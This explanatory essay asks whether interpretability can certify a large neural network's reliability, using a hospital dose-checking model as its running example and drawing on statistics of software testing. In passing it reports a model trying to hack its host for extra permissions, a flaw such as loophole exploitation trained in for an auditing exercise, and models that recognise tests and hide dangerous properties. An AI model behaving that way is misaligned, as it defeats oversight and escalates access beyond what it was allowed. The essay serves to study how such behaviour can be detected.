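# Can interpretability certify that a large neural network is reliable?

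## What it would mean to certify a network by looking inside it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal parts to learn what it computes, and tries to explain this in terms people can understand. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Because the weights determine what the network computes, some researchers and companies hope that studying them closely could show whether a system can be trusted.

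Suppose a hospital wants a large language model, a network that produces text, to check drug doses before a nurse gives them. The hospital asks an auditor for a signed statement that the model will let a dangerous dose through less than once in a million uses. The developer gives the auditor plenty of computing time and a copy of the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers. The auditor can run the model on any prescription and record every number it computes. Is this enough for the auditor to sign the statement?

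A bridge inspector starts from drawings in which an engineer recorded what each beam is for, but no such document exists for the model. A rough understanding of how these models work helps explain what the auditor has instead.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer first replaces each token with a list of several thousand numbers from a table learned during training. It then works only on these lists, one for each position in the text.

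The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them:

new list = old list + contribution of the attention heads + contribution of the neurons

Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to it instead of replacing it, so a result from an early layer can stay available to all the later ones.

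Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from them. In "fetch the morphine and dilute it", a head might put most of its weight for "it" on "morphine", which brings information about the drug to the position of "it". Neurons work within a single position. Each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, stays at or near zero unless the sum is large enough, and adds its result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

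The weights stay the same from one prescription to the next, but the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input, change. The auditor therefore has all of the weights but sees activations only for the inputs they have time to run.

### Why the design does not settle the behaviour

That description fits a model that checks doses well, one that checks them badly, and one with random weights that produces gibberish, because all three have the same architecture (the designed layout of layers and connections).

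In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared training to growing a plant on a trellis. People choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but nobody designs the mechanisms that emerge. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Studying the architecture would not have helped them, because training in such a flaw changes only the weights.

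A tiny example makes the same point more sharply. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and take away 12. A small transformer that learned the task arrived at something else, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount in their review of the field: a method from Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves. In outline, the network turns each number into an angle and combines the two angles with the school identity

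cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and the answer whose angle matches the total gets the highest score. It works perfectly well. Researchers understood it only in retrospect, after taking the trained network apart.

### The tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for taking a network apart: breaking it into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

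The obvious parts to examine are the neurons. This approach partly worked in networks that recognise images. Researchers found neurons that respond to wheels and neurons that respond to cars, and could trace how they connect. The car neuron becomes active when wheel neurons detect wheels in the lower part of the image region it covers and other visual signals also indicate a car. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that represents something recognisable. In language models, though, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, and attention heads have the same problem.

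The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to the field by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a toy example. Neurons 1 and 2 active together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. Activations can be ambiguous, because a sentence about a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a sentence about a cat eating bread. So the scheme works only while few concepts are active at once.

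A *sparse autoencoder* relies on that condition to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which rewrites a list of activations *x* as a much longer list *f* that is almost all zeros, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* of the original from *f* alone. In the standard form, training makes this sum as small as possible:

(x − x̂)² + λ · (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If the model stores concepts as combinations of neurons, each entry of *f*, called a feature, should come to match one concept. One feature that Anthropic found this way represents genres of music that express discontent. The company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024, and it uses another AI system to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model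 may hold a billion concepts or more, and 30 million is three per cent of a billion.

A *circuit* is a small set of components that together carry out one task. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature. The "Texas" and "capital" features together then activate "Austin". By 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a single model to contain millions.

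With *probes*, the researcher instead starts with a concept and looks for a trace of it in the activations. In Alexander's example, a model has three neurons, and averaging its activations over many texts about cats gives [0.8, 0, 0.35], which serves as the "cat direction". To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by the cat direction entry by entry and adds the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] score 0.70, which suggests the text is about cats, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. A probe takes little compute and often works, but it finds a correlation, and the network may not use the information the probe detects.

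To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations and watch the output, which is called an *intervention*. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations on any subject after Anthropic turned up the feature for it. An intervention can also have the opposite effect to the one a feature's label suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that a later model, Claude Mythos, had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions. Anthropic's researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code to see whether that would stop it, but the model became more aggressive. The features had apparently been part of reasoning like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it", so the labels may have been accurate even though the obvious prediction from them was wrong.

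### Reliability, certificates and audits

None of these tools was built to produce the statement the hospital wants.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what is required over a stated range of conditions and a stated period. The probability means little without the conditions, because a model that misses one dangerous dose in a million typed prescriptions might miss one in a hundred badly photographed ones. The number of missed doses also depends on scale. At one miss per million checks, the hospital, with a thousand checks a day, would let through about one dangerous dose in almost three years, while a national service with a million checks a day would let through about one every day.

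A *certificate* is a statement backed by evidence, with its chance of being wrong or its assumptions stated in advance. An example is "With 95% confidence, the model passes fewer than one dangerous dose per million typed prescriptions like last year's." A statement from experts that they studied the model closely and trust it is not a certificate, even if they are good, because nobody knows how often experts who say this are wrong. For the same reason, an interpretability method can't provide a certificate if nobody has measured its error rate.

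An *audit* is a systematic check of a stated claim about a system, by its developer or by an outsider (laws use the word in varying, narrower senses). It can end in a certificate, a finding that the claim is false, or no answer. Calling a model "auditable" therefore doesn't imply that an audit will certify it. The auditor can inspect every weight of the hospital's model, which makes it about as auditable as a model can be, but may still have no grounds to sign a certificate.

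There are four different things that the auditor might write at the end:

1. Nobody has seen the model fail.
2. The model passed a test suite.
3. The model will rarely fail in use.
4. The model cannot fail.

The first claim is true of any untested model. The second covers the cases that someone chose for the suite. The hospital asked for the third, which is about prescriptions that no doctor has written yet. Establishing it by testing alone would take millions of trials that resemble real use. The fourth covers every possible input within the stated conditions, however rare.

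Looking inside is attractive because the weights determine the model's output probabilities for every input, including inputs no one has tested. So an auditor with the weights already has the information needed to answer the hospital's question, or at least the part that depends on the network, but lacks a way to extract it.

### The argument for certification

The case for certifying a model by inspection rests on three premises.

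1. **Accuracy.** The explanation is true of the model.
2. **Completeness.** The explanation misses nothing that could cause the failure.
3. **Reach.** Facts about the inspected parts settle how the whole system behaves in use.

If all three premises hold, and the explanation contains no mechanism that would let dangerous doses through more often than the limit allows, the auditor can certify the network. Any one of the premises can fail even when the other two hold.

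Suppose the auditor finds a circuit that compares the prescribed dose with a maximum for the drug and the patient's weight, and triggers a warning when the dose is too high. Accuracy fails if the circuit actually responds to something that correlated with high doses in the auditor's examples, such as an unusual number of digits. Completeness fails if the circuit does what the auditor thinks, but a second mechanism cancels the warning whenever the note mentions a senior consultant. Reach fails if the auditor understands the network completely, but the hospital's software shortens long records and drops the patient's weight before the model receives them.

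The premises need not be certain, since a certificate may state its chance of being wrong. But even small doubts matter when the target is one failure in a million. Suppose the auditor is 99% sure of each of the three premises. The chance that at least one is false is then up to 3%. If the model in that case fails once in a thousand uses, that case alone can contribute 0.03 × 0.001, or thirty in a million, to the expected failure rate, which is thirty times the hospital's limit. So either the auditor must be far more confident in the premises than researchers usually are in an explanation, or something besides the explanation must limit the damage when a premise is false.

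Not all interpretability researchers aim this high. Sharkey and colleagues count a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is close to what a certificate requires, but achieving some other practical goal is a much lower standard, which Golden Gate Claude meets.

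Others do make the larger claim. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that certification bodies use evidence from models' circuits to validate claims about them, and that insurers use the same evidence to assess risk. In one example, a regulator inspects a model's circuits to confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms, but this is a position paper and the example is hypothetical. They acknowledge that current tools do not scale to the largest models, that the field lacks standard benchmarks, and that auditors could be misled by "explanation theater", their term for compelling accounts that collapse under scrutiny. They propose designing future models for inspection from the start, which does little to help an auditor judge an existing model.

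### The 2027 goal and what became of it

In the best-known statement of this hope, Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems: tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users bypass the model's safeguards, and gaps in its abilities. As in medicine, developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. The main reason to look inside is that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about the model. Amodei compares testing by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is clearly unreliable.

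The scan is useful as an independent check only if developers do not train the model to look good on it, so Amodei advises treating it like a hidden exam and using it sparingly during training.

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic's target was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet strongly that interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035).

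As worded, the 2027 goal would not give the hospital its certificate even if Anthropic met it, because the goal covers only "most" flaws and so falls short of the completeness premise. A scan that finds nine flaws out of ten leaves the tenth in place and doesn't show how often it will appear. Amodei also describes two larger hopes in the essay that do depend on completeness. He writes that better interpretability could help developers set bounds on the range of possible errors, and that looking inside a model might let them systematically block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards).

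Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company's public list of safety targets, does not include the 2027 goal. In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic called interpretability "an important part" of how it assesses whether its models behave as intended, and said that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include interpretability evidence. In that update it also retired the alignment goal that had covered this work, and it has not yet named a replacement.

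In its retired goal, archived in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic aimed for interpretability to yield "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", which is far less ambitious than detecting most problems. The company had high confidence in meeting the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, and it warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the release date allows. The October update does not settle whether Anthropic achieved even this smaller aim, because interpretability evidence can appear in every system card without adding much to what behavioural tests had already found.

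Amodei still sees a role for looking inside models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes the essay and lists interpretability as one of four areas that would gain from the time. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed the ability to look inside a model as one of several things that decide whether people keep control of it, along with careful training and a developer's willingness to hold a model back. The same essay says "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", which rules out the fourth of the auditor's statements. It also says the right choices can make the risks very small, which is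 a version of the third statement, though Amodei gives no number.

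## Whether reliability can be established without looking inside

The hospital's auditor could also test the model on many prescriptions without examining its weights. Some philosophers think evidence from such tests can justify trust in a machine that nobody understands. If they are right, certifying the model may not require interpretability.

### Relying on a process nobody can follow

The debate began with scientific simulations, which perform more steps than any group of people could check. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know every element that matters for justifying the result, and *essentially* opaque if human limits mean the person could never know them all. Large language models are opaque in this stronger sense, even to someone who has the weights, because they perform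 billions of calculations for each token.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that a scientist can have good reason to believe an opaque simulation's result without following the steps, as long as the simulation is reliable. This view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes one, the next will probably be good too.

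Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, only that it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists owe more than that, and they list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree, as one team did with two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
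- **Track record.** Similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Each of these needs its own support. For example, a simulation that uses random numbers is only as good as its random number generator, and somebody has to check the generator with another tool. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

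The hospital has less of this evidence than a climate scientist does. Little verification is possible, because nobody wrote down the function the weights were supposed to compute. A newly released model has hardly any track record. The auditor can still compare the model's answers with correct ones, compare it with other models and ask experts, which is mostly testing.

A high test score isn't enough for a reliabilist, though. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score was not just memorised noise. Durán argues that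 nobody should believe the network's classifications even so, because facial traits alone give no grounds for calling someone a criminal and developers can raise an accuracy figure by choosing the data and settings carefully.

Durán adds that looking inside wouldn't help, because it would only reveal the same facial measurements that produced the verdict. Durán concedes a possible reply in a footnote, that someone who sees those measurements might notice that none has any known connection with crime. That seems right, and it gives even someone who cares only about reliability a reason to look inside.

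### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the more practical argument that doctors can know a drug works without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and are still not certain why it works.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because those people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter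 development are never approved, although developers usually have a theory of why each should work.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it is in much of medicine, careful measurement deserves more weight than explanation. London also wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific task it has been validated for, and developers to compare it with current practice in trials and keep auditing it after release.

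One of London's examples shows how much the choice of test matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues had a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The data were correct, but asthmatics died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have turned away the people who needed it most. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

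London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. That's fair, but the network's predictions about asthmatics would have improved its score in a test against past records. To catch the problem before it affected patients, someone had to notice what the model had learned.

### What critics say is lost

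Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This matters to designers because an accurate tool helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. But the hospital's certificate is about how often the system fails, not whether doctors will use it.

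In a 2004 book, Humphreys suggested that where opacity is unavoidable, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that this gives up too early, because transparency helps people to explain results and to catch *artifacts*, unwanted results caused by a fault in the computation. Transparency is most useful when there is no independent answer to compare with. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and physicists have considered using a deep neural network for this job. If the network discarded evidence of a new particle, nobody could go back and find it.

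Creel distinguishes between knowing what rule a program follows, knowing how its code carries out the rule, and knowing what happened in one run on particular hardware and data. Someone with one kind of knowledge may lack the others. For instance, reading the code for a balloon-borne telescope would not reveal that cosmic rays had flipped bits in its electronics. A person could trace every neuron's response to an image in a small enough neural network and still not know the rule the network had learned.

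Another of Creel's examples fits the reliabilists' view at least as well. Cosmologists ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. They had to examine the numerical details to make the packages agree, but they exposed the errors by comparing outputs, which is close to the robustness analysis that Durán and Formanek recommend.

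The two sides are fairly close. Creel accepts that a system's record of success matters, and Durán and Formanek accept that somebody has to vouch for the methods behind that record. Neither side says how long a record the hospital would need, but the length can be calculated statistically.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of uses, and the auditor runs *n* independent tests drawn from the same kind of prescriptions that the hospital will see. The model passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes all of them is

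(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor wants the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record. By the usual convention, a failure rate is ruled out with 95% confidence if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline is therefore

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

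By the statistical *rule of three*, an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 3 times in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. At that upper limit, a hospital running a thousand checks a day would let through a dangerous dose about every three days.

An auditor needs about 3 million tests without a failure to support the claim that a model fails at most once in a million uses. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

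A model can also exceed the hospital's standard and still be likely to fail the test. A model that fails once in 3 million uses is three times better than the hospital asked for, but it has only about a 37% chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure. One failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to make the same claim. To have a 95% chance of passing all 3 million tests, a model needs to be nearly sixty times better than the standard.

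Somebody must also know the right answer to every test. A pharmacist who took one minute over each prescription would need 50,000 hours to check 3 million of them, or nearly thirty years of full-time work. The auditor can reduce this work by using knowledge of the task, because the model can let a dangerous dose through only when the prescription contains one. If one prescription in a thousand does, the model can miss one dangerous dose in a thousand and still meet the hospital's limit, and about 3,000 tests on dangerous prescriptions are enough if the model misses none. This works because the task is narrow and the hospital knows what a dangerous dose is. No one has a list of the inputs to test for a claim like "the model will not do anything seriously harmful".

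### Aircraft, reactors and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in systems with much stricter targets. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what evidence could ever show that software meets such a target.

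They used Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior beliefs and update them with the evidence. For an observer who begins with no useful beliefs about the failure rate, they found that after a time *t₀* without failures,

probability of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justifies only even odds of another thousand. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

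A shorter test can be enough only if the observer already has strong grounds for confidence. For example, someone who can test a system for a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running a million hours without failure, must essentially believe this before testing starts. Interpretability could in principle provide good grounds for that prior belief, but nearly all the confidence would then come from the explanation of the network rather than from the test.

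Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system was then likely to run before failing again. By the 130th, the ratio was 70. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests done before the fix become weaker evidence of reliability. This is a problem for language models, which developers retrain and update often.

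A developer's past successes provide only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If the observer again starts with no useful beliefs, and a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good products in a row, there is a one in twelve chance that the eleventh falls short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence would help somewhat, but not enough to reach the strictest targets.

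Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was over 1.1 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

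Testing time is less of a problem for the hospital. A flight control system reads ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and testers could run ten a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million years. A dose checker is closer to this second case, because a data centre could run 3 million prescriptions through it quickly. For language models, then, computing time is not the main obstacle to showing a failure rate of one in a million.

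Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests more feasible. The doubt is now whether the testing equipment can be trusted, including the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each answer is correct. Many developers now use a language model as the oracle. If it misses half of the dangerous answers, the auditor's bound on the failure rate doubles. If it shares a blind spot with the model under test, more tests will never reveal the fault.

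A related problem limits how much a second model helps as a safety check. Two models that each miss one dangerous dose in a thousand would both miss only one in a million if their errors were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately built programs tend to fail on the same ones. If both models make all their errors on the hardest 1% of cases, and each independently misses a tenth of those, each still misses one in a thousand overall. But both miss the same dose in one case in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their errors were independent across all cases.

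Regulators have dealt with these limits in different ways. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. Testing can support a claim of one in 10,000, because the rule of three requires an achievable 30,000 tests without a failure. Civil aviation regulators certified software by checking that developers had followed good practice, and the industry's standard deliberately gave no figure for software errors. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320 software it had certified.

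Aviation's approach may produce good software, but it doesn't produce a certificate of reliability under the definition used for the hospital, because nobody has stated the chance that the claim of reliability is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini still consider the lack of good data on how well such practices work a missed opportunity. They also say that what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and that their earlier paper is often misread as claiming a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000.

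Driverless cars are hard to prove reliable by test driving because fatal accidents are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the fleets of that time tens or even hundreds of years. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. This figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

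A large fleet can collect those miles once it is on the road, but by then the public is part of the test. Even a long record of reliable use doesn't rule out a large failure. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### Tests that do not resemble use

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure measured in one setting into a figure for another. Software also lacks the continuity that lets an engineer infer that a bridge holding forty tonnes will also hold thirty-nine. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks almost identical.

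The overall failure rate is an average over all the kinds of input that a system receives, weighted by how common each kind is. If 1% of the hospital's prescriptions arrive as photographs, and the model misses a dangerous dose in one photograph out of a hundred, those photographs alone contribute

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

This is a hundred times the hospital's limit. If the auditor tested only typed prescriptions, 3 million clean results would not reveal it.

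Unlike the hospital, which can list the forms a prescription may take, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list everything that people might type. After release, users also find new tasks for the model and connect it to new software. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps in a row, its earlier actions determine what input it receives next, so a small difference at the start can lead it into situations that no test covered.

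The assumption fails under deliberate misuse, because someone looking for a jailbreak doesn't draw prompts at random. A model might fail on only one prompt in a million, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others.

### Two models with the same test record

The calculations also assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Espresso machines and flight computers do, but language models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently.

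A model can behave differently in tests without anything as sophisticated as deception. If the auditor's made-up patients all have round-number weights and 1 January birthdays, training could have left the model more careful when prescribing for patients like these. The 3 million clean results would then show only how it behaves with artificial patients.

The more worrying case is a model that has a dangerous property and conceals it during tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test result can rule this out, because such a model produces the same record as one that never had the property. Their position paper applies the argument to laws that require evidence that, for example, a model has no hidden objectives.

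Bayes' rule shows why more tests don't help. Call the model that hides the property H and the model that lacks it L. After the auditor has seen the test record,

new odds of H against L = old odds × (chance of this record from H ÷ chance of this record from L)

If H hides the property perfectly, both models have the same chance of producing the record, whether it contains ten tests or 3 million. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds don't change.

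Tests can provide some evidence against H if it hides imperfectly. If L always passes and H fails a fraction *s* of tests, then *n* clean tests multiply the odds of H relative to L by (1 − s)ⁿ. When *s* is one in a thousand, 3,000 clean tests make H about twenty times less likely relative to L. But the auditor doesn't know *s* and can't learn it from clean tests alone. The auditor has to estimate it another way, such as from experiments on models with a known hidden flaw, and those models may be worse at hiding than the model being audited.

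One way around the problem is to make tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, for example by replaying real prescriptions through the hospital's own software. A model that behaves well in these tests should also behave well in ordinary use, even if it has a dangerous property that the tests don't reveal. This is a good solution for the dose checker, but a weaker one when the dangerous behaviour depends on a situation the tester can't reproduce, such as a future date or real control over something valuable.

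Testing is therefore still useful. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability, since one clear demonstration settles it. They also consider tests sufficient to establish limits on bias and robustness to specified changes in the input, because testers can observe and count the relevant behaviour, although the limits hold only for inputs like the ones tested. They consider tests insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive. Testers who fail to make a model do something dangerous have learned that their methods didn't work, but not that the model can't do it.

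The hospital's claim falls between these groups because it is that the model does not fail often, but only on a narrow task with known right answers. Testing can support this claim if the prescriptions are representative, the oracle that judges the answers is sound and the model cannot recognise the test. An auditor can rarely establish all three conditions for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for unpredictable purposes.

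An auditor who could read the weights well enough could tell H from L even though their test records are identical. Seth and Sankarapu say that claims about hidden objectives and deception need evidence from inside the model, but that interpretability is not yet mature enough to support such claims on its own.

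## Whether explanations of a model's parts are true of the model

Evidence from inside the model can support a certificate only if the auditor knows it is accurate. Accuracy is hard to establish because most published accounts of what happens inside a language model describe a second network, which researchers trained to imitate part of the model.

### Reading a stand-in

Researchers began using stand-ins because single neurons seemed unreadable, which is the reason Anthropic (2023) gave for moving from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. A *transcoder* instead imitates a layer's computation by learning to produce the same output as the layer's neurons from the same input, using only a few features at a time.

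Neither kind of stand-in is a perfect copy. For a sparse autoencoder,

x = x̂ + e

where *x* is the model's activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt version and *e* is the error. The auditor reads the features that make up *x̂*, but the model computes with *x*, and nothing in the explanation describes *e*.

Anthropic (2025) traced circuits like the one for Dallas and Austin in a modified model, in which transcoders replaced the neurons. Researchers can make such a model's output match the original's for a particular input by adding back what the transcoders missed, but this correction is a list of unexplained numbers that works only for that input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this partly defeats the purpose of finding the mechanism the model uses across inputs.

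A common way to measure how much the error matters is to replace *x* with *x̂* in the model and compare the increase in prediction error with the increase from replacing *x* with zeros. If zeros raise the error by 10 units and the stand-in raises it by 0.5, the stand-in preserves 95% of what the activations contributed. But this is an average over ordinary text. Suppose the mechanism that lets a dangerous dose through is active in one text in a million. A stand-in has a limited number of features, and training allocates them to whatever reduces the average error most, so the stand-in can omit this mechanism and still score very well.

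### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each place has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 in every thousand will pass.

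*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It recommends running each method on a network known to have learned nothing, to see whether the method still produces an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, and some of the maps still looked plausible. If a map outlines a bird just as well for a random network, it can't be showing how the trained network recognises birds.

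In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, so the same word never produced the same numbers twice.

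They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words in a set of examples really activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found that these scores separated trained from random networks well.

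A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into similar numbers every time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to the word "dose", and a language model can describe it correctly, but that isn't evidence that the network learned anything. However, when Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each feature, they found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while most features in the random models still responded to only one word or a few.

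Heap and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders may still capture real information about trained models. In an experiment on chess, another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But an auditor still can't treat an average score of 0.8 for a model's features as an accuracy rate, because a network with random weights might get the same score.

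Probes have a similar weakness, and Méloux and colleagues show how to test for it. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies do at least as well as the trained model, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

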